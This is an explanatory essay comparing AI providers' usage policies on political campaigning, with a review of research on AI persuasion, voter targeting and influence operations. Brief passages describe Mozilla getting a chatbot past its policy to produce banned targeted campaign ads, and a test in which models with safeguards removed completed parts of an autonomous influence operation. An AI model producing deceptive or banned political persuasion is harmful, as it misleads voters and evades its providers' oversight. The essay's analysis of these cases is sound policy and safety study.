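# AI Providers' Usage Policies as Private Rules for Political Speech

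## What are AI usage policies, and in what sense do they work as law?

An AI usage policy is a provider's published list of what people may and may not do with its AI models. A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others, and its customers accept the policy as part of the contract that gives them access. Most entries cover subjects such as malware, fraud and child abuse. A few cover politics, including whether a campaign may use a chatbot to draft a speech, clone a voice or answer voters' questions. The policies have effective dates, exceptions, penalties and appeals, and scholars have started to describe them in legal terms, although no legislature passed them.

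### One request and the layers that can stop it

Suppose a city council candidate asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write 5,000 emails to voters, each tailored to what the campaign knows about the recipient. The emails are truthful and will go out under the candidate's name.

Statutes are the outermost layer, and they do not obviously target truthful campaign email. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) backs a US federal bill that would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The bill would not cover the council candidate's email, which is truthful and not about a federal candidate.

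The terms of service, the general contract between company and user, come next. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026 for individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, require users to follow the usage policies and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". The terms contain nothing about elections, but they make the documents further down binding on users.

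OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, 2026, list "political campaigning" as a forbidden use, on the same line as lobbying and election interference, but don't define it. Read literally, the ban would rule out help with a stump speech.

OpenAI defines the term in a help-centre article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, online since at least June 2026. It means "scaled campaign messaging", which is material generated or distributed in volume for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may draft a speech for a person to deliver, but they may not create individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews them first, or use the service to work out which voter should get which message. The request is therefore prohibited, probably on both counts, though these rules appear in the least formal document of the set. OpenAI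 gives its usage policies an effective date and a public changelog, while the help article shows only how long ago it was last changed.

The remaining layers apply to the model rather than the user. OpenAI's Model Spec is a behaviour document that, on politics, commits ChatGPT to being objective by default and to not manipulating users. Klyman's April 2024 survey, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, distinguishes such documents, which govern the model's conduct, from usage policies, which govern the user's. Klyman adds that behaviour policies usually go much further. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite without forbidding users to produce rude text.

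If the candidate is using a product that another business (the operator) built on the model, the operator has probably added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. A bank's assistant told to discuss only accounts would refuse the request for emails even if no election rule applied. Automated classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, may also intervene. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the cloud company may run such detection on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, to catch breaches of its own policies or the model makers'.

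The last layer is trained refusal, where the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests. These refusals may not match the written policy. When OpenAI's policy expressly banned campaign material aimed at specific demographics, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to produce personalised campaign ads in about five minutes. The test is old and provides little evidence about current models, but it does show that banning a use and training a model to refuse it are separate tasks.

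Another provider can treat the same request differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* governs the Claude models and, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, took effect on November 12, 2026. It bars automated mass messages to voters if they conceal their artificial origin. Emails that disclose the use of AI would probably be allowed, although Anthropic still prohibited voter and campaign targeting as recently as August 2025. The company's testing also suggests that such emails would be allowed. In April 2026 Anthropic ran 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and counted requests for campaign content among the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

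### How contract gives the policy its force

An AI company can set conditions on a service that a candidate wants, but it cannot fine the candidate as a regulator can. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, make the usage policy part of the contract, and anyone who opens Claude has agreed to it. Anthropic may revise the terms at its discretion, and anyone who keeps using the service after a new version is posted has agreed to the changes. The main penalty is loss of access. OpenAI, for example, may suspend or close an account once it determines that the user broke the terms or the usage policies.

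Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, which OpenAI has since updated, a business customer has an extra duty not to let its end users break OpenAI's policies. The customer is responsible for whatever they do through its product, and must cover OpenAI's losses if a third party brings a claim over use that breached the agreement. OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend an offender's account, and can suspend it directly if the customer is slow. So if the council candidate switches from ChatGPT to a campaign-software firm's email writer that runs on OpenAI's service, the ban still applies through the firm's contract with OpenAI.

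Usage policies can also bind customers who get a model through a cloud company. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's commercial terms of August 18, 2025, which bind "Customer and its Users" to the usage policy and allow Anthropic to suspend the customer over any one user's breach. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, a developer agrees to the licence for another company's model by making a first software call to it. AWS advises organisations that want to read the licence first to block access until they have.

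At the far end of the chain, the rules can be just a list of other companies' policies. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (June 2026), a short table from the software company Optro, refers customers to policies from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS. Copies of policies can also become outdated. In its documentation, the data company Databricks hosts a printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from November 7, 2025, including the political clause, but OpenAI has since replaced that version.

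The pass-through also has gaps. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and tells customers that they are running the same models as OpenAI, but it applies different rules. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for enterprise AI services does not ban campaigning as such, but it forbids simulating the voice or image of politicians, even with their consent. Under that code, the 5,000 emails look permissible if they disclose the use of AI, but a recorded greeting in the candidate's own cloned voice does not.

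### What the policies looked like in 2024

Klyman surveyed these documents at an early stage, comparing the policies of 30 developers. Nineteen were based in the United States, and 12 let anyone download their flagship model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Some developers had a standalone policy, while others put the restrictions in their terms of service or in the model's licence. Klyman doubted how well the licences worked, because the enforceability of one common family of them was untested and few people had the job of enforcing them. He thought they might deter misuse anyway, since most companies and users are not bad actors.

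Developers shared most of their prohibitions, but politics was among the exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Midjourney explicitly prohibited political uses such as campaigning or lobbying, while Google, Meta and ElevenLabs did not. AI21 Labs had an unusually concrete rule on distribution, which forbade customers to post generated content automatically to any public site where more than 100 people might see it. Baidu and DeepSeek banned content "subverting state power", closely following the wording of Chinese regulatory guidance, so their private rule partly passed on a government one.

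Developers disclosed little about how they enforced their policies. Klyman cited a 2023 index of ten leading developers. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the policy, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced it. He also pointed out that a large customer could negotiate a custom contract, in which case the list available to the public and regulators would not apply to that customer.

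Much of this has since changed, as Anthropic's changes show. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) later compared documents from five providers, dated November 2025, and found provisions on undermining democratic processes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none at DeepSeek or xAI.

### Private rulemaking

In private rulemaking, a body that is not a public authority sets general, enforced rules of conduct. Legal scholars often use the older term "private ordering". Su and Chan (2025), in *Assembling platform governance as private ordering in the age of generative AI*, adopt an existing definition of private ordering as voluntary self-regulation by private parties through means outside the law. They prefer the term to "self-governance" because it conveys that policy documents are contracts and also resemble public rules.

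Usage policies resemble law fairly closely. Their rules are general. OpenAI, for example, applies its campaign restrictions to every user, not only to official campaigns. The rules also carry sanctions and need interpretation. The help-centre article explains the one-line ban roughly as a tax office's guidance explains a tax statute. Providers can also grant something like a legal dispensation. OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for chosen partners, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers.

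Usage policies lack public authority and the institutions that usually come with it. Nobody elected the people who wrote OpenAI's campaigning clause. OpenAI drafts the rule, interprets it, watches for breaches, imposes penalties, hears appeals and grants exceptions, while a constitution would divide these jobs among separate bodies. Courts have a limited role. OpenAI's terms for individuals send most disputes to a private arbitrator, rule out class actions, and cap the company's liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still go to small claims court. But an arbitrator's task is to resolve claims under the contract, not to judge whether a ban on mass campaign email is good for democracy. The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech doesn't apply either, because it restrains government,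 not companies.

The analogy with law holds up well for the form of usage policies and their effect on people who depend on the service, but poorly for where the rules come from. Like a restaurant's dress code, they apply to people who have agreed to them and can leave. Our candidate can try a provider with a different rule, which is much easier than escaping a statute. This agreement is weak, though. Davidson and colleagues note that users tend not to read terms at all, and that vague wording leaves even careful readers guessing at what the company meant. Leaving also helps less when the next product runs on the same model. And the voters, who have some stake in what campaigns may send them, never agreed to the policies.

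### Code, governors and the difference from social media

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that the design of software regulates people's behavior, as law, social norms and markets do. Usage policies work like speed limits, which drivers can ignore at the risk of a fine, while trained refusals and classifiers work like speed bumps, which slow the car directly.

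What an AI model's design lets users do often differs from what the written policy allows. Mozilla was able to generate ads that the written rule forbade. Conversely, Anthropic warns that its real-time safeguards may block an output and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy.

Kate Klonick, also a legal scholar, applied this kind of thinking to social media in 2018 and called the platforms the "new governors" of online speech. As Su and Chan describe her work, platforms set the rules for what people may post, build systems to enforce them, and revise them in response to governments, the press, outside groups and their own users. AI providers fit that description well, but the comparison with content moderation fails in a few respects.

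A social network mostly moderates posts that users have already written, often after other people have read them, whereas a chatbot refuses before any text exists. A candidate who is refused help with emails therefore has no deleted post to show a journalist or a judge. The loss is smaller in one respect than with a takedown, which cuts off an audience. The candidate loses cheap labour but can still write the emails by hand and send them.

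Users also often cannot tell which rule led to a refusal, because a system prompt, a classifier and the model's training can all produce much the same polite message. There may not even be a written rule. For example, Microsoft reserves the right to limit answers on sensitive topics or current events even where nothing in its code of conduct prohibits them.

Usage policies also differ from platform rules in their reach. Facebook's rules on posts apply on Facebook, while a provider's rules follow its model into other companies' products. In a January 2026 announcement that Davidson and colleagues quote, OpenAI said that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. That figure is a lower bound on the models' reach, since it covers one topic in one product and excludes people who use the same models through other software. A reseller can substitute its own written policy,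 as Microsoft has done, but the refusals are harder to replace because the developer trained them into the model.

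## What do the main providers allow and forbid in politics?

The large American providers all forbid people to deceive voters with their models, in some cases only through a general rule against deception. They differ over persuasion that is truthful and open about its source. OpenAI restricts such persuasion when a campaign automates it or produces it in volume, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI mostly do not restrict it.

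### Deception or volume

OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging applies even when the messages are true and a staff member approves each one. Its help-centre guidance also forbids automating campaign outreach or connecting campaign content to an outside tool that distributes it. On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, OpenAI confirmed that the ban was still in force and covered images and video.

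Anthropic's rules mainly forbid political uses that mislead people. Its policy of November 12, 2026 bars users from sending mass messages that conceal their artificial origin, fabricating a candidate's statements, spreading false information about voting procedures, or using deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. A separate section covers influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion that hide who is behind them. It bars fake personas, fake news outlets, hidden sponsorship, and planting material that misstates its origin in sources that search engines and AI systems draw on. The policy also forbids selling tools for any of this. It no longer includes the earlier ban on voter and campaign targeting, and it does not restrict messages merely because they are personalised.

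Google, Meta and xAI write much less about elections in their policies. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on December 17, 2024, has a single clause that touches on elections. It prohibits misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" made "in order to deceive". Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers one generation of its downloadable models, has no election clause. It bans disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation and fake online engagement in any field. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with the same prohibitions on illegal and violent uses.

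Meta has specific election rules, but they apply to its social networks. Meta (2026) describes how it enforces policies on Facebook, Instagram and Threads against inaccurate information about when, where and how to vote. The analyst Tim Bernard (2026) compared the companies' plans in June and found nothing in Meta's election statement about safeguards for Llama or for its chatbot, Meta AI. A false polling date written with Llama therefore falls under the general disinformation ban, and a specific election rule applies only once someone posts it on Facebook.

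Bernard also found no clear election policy at xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. The company has since issued new rules under the name SpaceXSI, but its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, 2026, still doesn't mention elections or campaigns. The policy's general clauses would still apply to a campaign. They forbid deceptive impersonation, defamation, spam and fabricated endorsements.

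The bans on falsehood also treat honest mistakes differently. Suppose the council candidate's email gives the wrong date for early voting because someone misread a calendar. Google's clause requires an intent to deceive, so the email wouldn't breach it. Anthropic bans "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" and doesn't mention intent, so on a literal reading the email would breach its policy. Meta's position is unclear because the Llama policy lists disinformation under a heading about intentional deception, but Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* defines the term to include false information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive".

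Anthropic's clause covers claims about candidates, parties and policies as well as voting dates. Campaigns argue constantly about whether a description of a rival's tax plan is misleading, and the clause leaves that judgment to Anthropic. A rule against deception can therefore reach further into ordinary political argument than it first appears to. OpenAI's restriction on volume is cruder, but nobody has to decide who is right about the tax plan in order to apply it. (OpenAI bans deceit as well, so it doesn't escape the problem altogether.)

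The policies also differ on whether a campaign may stay silent about its use of AI. Google and Meta forbid users to claim that a human produced the output, and an email that doesn't mention AI makes no such claim. Anthropic's policy uses the word "conceal", and it isn't clear whether that covers silence. For chatbots that talk to the public, Anthropic requires the operator to disclose the AI at the start of each session or in the interface. SpaceXSI forbids "not being transparent regarding your use of AI". On its face, this is the strictest of the four rules, but the examples that follow it, such as phishing and fake accounts, suggest that the company has fraud in mind.

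### The council candidate's six tasks

Suppose the city council candidate now wants six things:

- a draft of a speech;
- the 5,000 truthful, personalised emails;
- a public chatbot that answers voters' questions;
- an image attacking the opponent;
- a ranking of named voters by how persuadable they are;
- a letter lobbying a state senator for bus funding.

The table shows how each policy's wording applies to these tasks. In a real dispute, the provider's interpretation would prevail, at least at first. The image has two rows because a fake photograph and an obvious cartoon fall under different clauses.

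| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3) | xAI (SpaceXSI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech draft | Allowed: remarks that a person will deliver | Allowed: no clause against it | Allowed: no clause against it | Allowed: no clause against it | Allowed: no clause against it |
| 5,000 personalised emails | Forbidden: individualised campaign messages | Allowed if they disclose AI; unclear if silent (concealment clause) | Allowed unless they are spam | Allowed unless they are spam | Allowed if open about AI and not spam |
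| Public chatbot | Forbidden: public-facing campaign chatbots | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI | Allowed if it doesn't pose as human (provenance clause) | Allowed if it doesn't pose as human | Allowed if open about AI |
| Realistic fake photo of opponent | Forbidden: likeness without consent | Forbidden: misleading information about candidates | Forbidden: deceptive actions | Forbidden: disinformation | Forbidden: "false light" |
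| Obvious cartoon of opponent | Unclear: may count as scaled messaging | Unclear: ban on humiliating individuals | Unclear: ban on insulting others | Unclear: bullying and defamation | Unclear: "false light" |
| Ranking of voters | Forbidden: profiling | Unclear: scoring of social behaviour | Unclear: depends on data law | Unclear: depends on data law | Unclear: privacy clause |
| Lobbying letter | Unclear: bans "lobbying" without defining it | Allowed if the sponsor is open | Allowed: no clause against it | Allowed: no clause against it | Allowed: no clause against it |

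OpenAI differs from the other providers on the emails and the chatbot. It bans any automated campaign system that interacts with voters, donors, supporters, the media or the public. Read literally, the ban covers even a bot that only lists the candidate's events. The candidate could build a persuasive chatbot on Claude, as long as it told voters that it was an AI and didn't mislead them.

Ranking voters by persuadability is a harder case. Anthropic no longer bans voter targeting as such, but a section on surveillance forbids users to score individuals on "their trustworthiness or social behavior" without notice or consent. The clause reads like a ban on social credit systems, but a persuadability score built from donations, petition signatures and rally attendance is arguably also an assessment of social behaviour. The same section forbids tracking people's online activities or associations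 without consent, including through previously collected data. It exempts aggregated and anonymised analysis, so a ranking of neighbourhoods would probably be allowed, while a ranking of named voters might not.

OpenAI's usage policies address the ranking more directly: besides the rule against matching voters to messages, they prohibit classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by profiling. Campaigns may still analyse data for budgeting, operations and trends. The candidate can ask ChatGPT how turnout has shifted across precincts, but not which residents of a street are worth visiting.

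Google and Meta mostly defer to the law on voter data. Both prohibit the use of personal data without any legally required consent, so whether a campaign may use its voter file depends on where the campaign is and how it got the file. SpaceXSI forbids uses that violate a person's privacy but doesn't say how that applies to voter data.

### OpenAI's broad ban and its narrow guidance

Taken literally, the ban on "political campaigning" in OpenAI's usage policies also covers the speech draft. The ban appears in a list under the heading "Empower people". The sentence introducing the list is about manipulation, deception and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and it ends with "including any use for", which suggests that OpenAI treats campaigning itself as one of those harms. One could still argue from the sentence's focus on those harms that OpenAI bans only manipulative campaigning.

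The help-centre article is far more permissive than the formal policy. Besides help with speeches, OpenAI lets campaigns brainstorm slogans, summarise polling, prepare staff memos and plan events. Bernard pointed out in June 2026 that this narrower restriction contrasts with the formal policy. OpenAI has since revised that policy but kept the broad phrase on campaigning. The changelog entry for the revision covers model training, children, high-stakes uses and national security, among other subjects, but doesn't mention campaigning. In the current version, the phrase carries a link, presumably to the help-centre article.

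A candidate can probably rely on the narrow reading. OpenAI's election statement describes internal briefings, planning, everyday writing and translation for campaigns as allowed under the usage policies. The company would find it hard to suspend someone for a stump speech after publishing that. However, the main policy still uses the broad phrase.

The narrow definition is also unclear in borderline cases, because OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". The size of the audience seems to matter less than whether a person delivers the message. A speech that 50,000 people watch on television is allowed because a person delivers it. A telephone script that 200 volunteers read to 5,000 voters is also allowed, since the guidance permits scripts for people to deliver. If the campaign sends the same words to those voters as text messages, it breaks the rule.

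Scale would be a workable test, but OpenAI doesn't apply it consistently. Its examples of forbidden material include "posts" and "comments" but don't specify how many. One Facebook post announcing a fundraiser could fall under that entry or under the permitted "everyday writing". Translation is similarly unclear, because campaigns may translate with ChatGPT but are warned against any workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content". Translating a staff memo into Spanish is clearly allowed, but translating a leaflet for 3,000 Spanish-speaking households probably isn't, even though a human translator would produce much the same leaflet.

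The rule on lobbying is even less clear, because OpenAI hasn't defined the term. The help article's subtitle mentions guidance on lobbying, but the definition that follows covers only advocacy about candidates, parties and ballot measures. The candidate's letter about bus funding concerns none of these, so it isn't campaigning, but it is lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word. Read literally, the term also covers any citizen's letter to a senator written with ChatGPT's help. It would be odd for OpenAI to permit a campaign speech and forbid that letter. The company probably means professional or mass lobbying, but the article doesn't make this clear.

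The letter is easier to judge under Anthropic's text, which forbids misrepresenting or intentionally hiding who is sponsoring a message meant to influence officials. The candidate is signing the letter, so its sponsor is not hidden. A thousand letters from invented constituents would break both companies' rules, and OpenAI lists "fake voter letters" among its prohibited examples.

### Attack images and cloned voices

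All five policies in the table forbid an unlabelled fake photograph of the opponent taking a bribe. OpenAI's clause is the most precise, forbidding the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Bernard notes that Anthropic offers no models that generate images, video or audio, so the question is mostly theoretical for that company. Its policy would still apply to a user who had Claude write a false caption for the photograph.

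Every provider has a general clause that could prohibit a political cartoon, even an obvious one that shouldn't fool anyone. Google prohibits content that facilitates "the insulting of others", which would cover many political cartoons. Anthropic forbids users to shame or humiliate individuals. Meta forbids bullying and defamation. SpaceXSI forbids portraying a person "in a false light", a phrase from American privacy law for publicity that gives a misleading and offensive impression of someone. A caricature of a political opponent asleep on a pile of unpaid bills arguably breaks all of these rules.

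The exceptions help only partly. Google may make exceptions for artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody and satire from its rule on impersonation, but not from its rule on humiliation. Neither company is likely to suspend someone over a gentle cartoon of a city councillor. But neither policy explicitly protects political mockery, and users can't tell from the texts how harsh a cartoon can be.

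OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging also applies to images. The candidate can presumably show a single cartoon to friends, but using the same cartoon in an ad campaign breaks the rule, even if it is clearly a joke, because it is then campaign material against a candidate, distributed in volume.

Both OpenAI and Google added limits to their products before the midterms. Since October, OpenAI has responded to requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, with cartoon-style illustrations. The company wants to prevent people from mistaking an invented scene for evidence while leaving room for social commentary. A cartoon that tells voters the wrong election day still breaks its usage policies. Laurie Richardson (2026), Google's vice president for trust and safety, describes Google's extra protections in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm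 elections* as limits on "misleading election-related images" but doesn't explain what they block.

Google's published standards for the model's own answers add little. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists types of output Gemini should avoid, but elections aren't among them. The entry on harmful factual errors mentions health, safety and finances, so it doesn't clearly cover telling a voter the wrong polling place. In *We're committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, Google states a general aim of designing its AI tools to be neutral and to offer a range of perspectives when someone asks for an opinion.

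Campaigns can easily combine tools, for instance by writing a script in one and recording it in another, so the rules of specialised image and voice companies matter too. According to the tracking site ConductAtlas, the image generator Midjourney bans pictures for political campaigns or for influencing an election, which fits what Klyman found in 2024. The tracker's exact wording may be unreliable, since the same page attributes to Google's policy a sentence about deepfakes that isn't in Google's text. If the ban is as broad as it sounds, Midjourney forbids friendly posters of a candidate as well as attacks on an opponent.

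When Klyman surveyed providers' policies, ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had no explicit ban on political uses. By June 2026, Bernard counted it among the smaller companies with policies specifically on elections. OpenAI's likeness clause, unlike Microsoft's 2025 rule on politicians' voices, allows imitation with consent. A candidate could therefore agree to have OpenAI's tools imitate their voice, but not for robocalls, which OpenAI's campaigning guidance separately prohibits.

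### Microsoft, Perplexity, Mistral and the Chinese providers

Microsoft's April 2025 code appeared to allow the speech as well as the disclosed emails, but not a realistic image of the opponent. Microsoft made several promises about political deepfakes before the 2024 elections, but Bernard found no updated statement for 2026.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, appears closer to OpenAI. According to Bernard, it prohibits use for political campaigns. Read literally, that would rule out the emails, the chatbot, both kinds of attack image, the voter ranking and even the speech. The lobbying letter might be allowed, because it has nothing to do with the candidate's election. As with OpenAI's main policy, a ban this broad raises doubt about whether the company really means to stop a candidate from polishing a speech. Bernard says the French provider Mistral also has rules specifically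 on elections, but he doesn't describe them, so it is unclear which of the six tasks they would allow.

Chinese providers' political rules protect the state. Klyman found in 2024 that Baidu and DeepSeek banned subverting state power, but these bans don't obviously cover campaign emails or voter chatbots. An American council candidate might therefore face fewer written restrictions at DeepSeek than at OpenAI. A dissident, though, would worry far more about a vague ban on subversion than about a ban on bulk email.

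### Political ads inside chatbots

OpenAI bars candidates from buying ads in ChatGPT, as well as from using it to write to voters in bulk. The company began showing ads in some of its consumer products in 2026, and its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, disallow political content. OpenAI had announced the ban for "this cycle", but the updated version, published after the midterms, still contains it. Under the policy, political ads are "currently" disallowed, which leaves OpenAI room to accept them later.

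OpenAI's ad ban is broader than its ban on campaign messaging. Advertisers may not advocate on public policy or contested social issues, including taxes, climate policy and immigration enforcement, even when no election is near. They also may not encourage people to vote, whichever side they favour. OpenAI rejects ads from government bodies, including public service announcements, so a county election office can't pay to show ChatGPT users its opening hours. However, OpenAI now shows users US voting locations and deadlines from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local election officials.

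OpenAI's ad placement rules also treat conversations involving political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilisation as unsuitable for commercial ads. Someone drafting a speech for the council candidate, for example, shouldn't see an ad for running shoes beside it. A passing mention of politics doesn't necessarily rule out ads, because OpenAI considers whether the subject is central to the conversation.

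Google and Meta have long sold political advertising and still accept it on conditions. Google's *Political content* policy requires political ads to comply with the law, including election "silence periods" where they apply. Election advertisers must also verify themselves, state who paid, and disclose synthetic or digitally altered content, as Richardson explains. Under *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, Meta requires advertisers to complete an authorisation process and reserves the right to restrict such ads. These rules cover the companies' advertising in general and don't establish that a campaign can buy ads inside Gemini or Meta AI.

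The practical difference between Google and OpenAI is still large for the council candidate. The campaign can write a truthful ad in Gemini, label any synthetic footage, and pay Google to show the ad to voters. OpenAI would help the candidate rehearse the speech but would refuse to run the ad.

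## What harms are the rules meant to prevent, and how strong is the evidence?

Providers' political rules respond to five main fears. Chatbots might persuade voters, campaigns might use personal data to target individuals with persuasion, hidden groups might create large numbers of fake personas and fake news sites, fabricated videos might smear candidates, and voters might get the wrong date or place for voting. Researchers have studied the first two most carefully, although mostly in paid surveys rather than in real campaigns.

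### Persuasion by conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared people the model had tried to persuade with a control group. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.1 points. A conversation with the same model moved it about 3 points more than the message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

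The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Telling them to provide information and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than storytelling or moral appeals did. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested support for candidates rather than issues in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. In the US, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around 10 points. Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than video ads typically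 produce. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so it's unclear how well the results apply to real politics. But this also means disclosure didn't stop the persuasion. Anthropic's policy allows a campaign chatbot that announces it is an AI, and such a rule probably protects voters' right to know whom they're talking to more than it helps them resist the argument.

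Two follow-ups in 2026 strengthened the case for concern. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research and could win cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

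The other follow-up, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured behaviour. The researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults and asked models to persuade them to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed the most minds weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, so earlier findings about attitudes may not predict behaviour well. Participants were paid for their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle outside a survey.

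I think these results support rules on chatbots that argue with voters, especially a rule on accuracy, more than they support a ban on bulk email.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that one-way AI-written messages shifted attitudes among 4,829 participants, even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban. But leaflets written by people persuade too, and campaigns exist to persuade voters. To justify a ban on truthful, open persuasion, a provider has to argue that persuasion can be too effective. One such argument, from the debating study, is that contests could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI instead of who has the stronger case.

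### Voter targeting

Bans on personalised messages seem to assume that a message written for one voter works much better than one written for everyone. The *Science* experiments found little support for this. A conversation without personalisation moved opinion by 8.5 points, and personalisation added 0.43. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation, including giving the model each participant's explanation of their views and training models on data such as age, gender and party. None added more than a point.

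Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in the United States, where microtargeted AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, however, cites earlier work in which microtargeting was effective in a variety of settings, and argues that language models could remove the labour of profiling people and writing to each of them. Lower costs matter even if the gain per voter is small. Still, the council candidate's campaign would probably lose very little by sending all 5,000 voters the same well-argued email.

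These experiments tested the wording of messages, but targeting also includes choosing whom to contact, which may matter more. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign that can tell these groups apart can send arguments to the first and reminders to the second. OpenAI's bans on profiling and on matching voters to messages cover such selection, but the evidence on personalised wording can't show whether those bans are worthwhile.

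Privacy provides a separate justification. When Anthropic kept its targeting ban in August 2025, it described the prohibited activity as "misleading or invasive". A file of guesses about a voter's religion or money worries is invasive even if it never helps win a vote. This concern supports a rule about what data a campaign may use and what consent it needs, similar to the clauses Google and Meta already have, but not a ban on messaging a parent about schools when the parent has asked the campaign about them.

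The question will probably become more pressing. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that the data that AI companies gathered during the midterms will help target future ads at very narrow audiences.

### Influence operations

Influence operations used to need many writers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes the company's first test of whether models can plan and run such an operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, two models, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. It gave neither the number of tasks nor an example, so it's hard to tell how close the two models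 came to running a working campaign, though newer models can probably do more.

Real influence operations in 2026 used AI heavily but mostly failed to find an audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine that the company disrupted. One, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. It had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the stories, but hardly any real readers responded. Anthropic put it in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

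A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for daily radio broadcast. Anthropic rated this operation highest among its election and propaganda cases, placing it in category four. AI made the material easier to write, but the operator still depended on an established radio station to reach listeners.

OpenAI's reports are broadly consistent with this. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence that two sets of accounts, probably from China, had any meaningful reach beyond their own activity. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake expert institute with relatively small audiences. An Iranian operation had more success. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), its operators tried to place almost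 100 fabricated stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized outlets, and legitimate outlets published some of them.

Providers know only about the operations they catch, and Anthropic loses sight of content once it leaves Claude. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, describes threat reports as offering a "glimpse" of changing tactics, which seems right. Audience size can also be a poor measure of harm. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group cloned an activist's Telegram account and used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts. Very few people were involved, but some were inside Iran, where a careless political remark can be dangerous.

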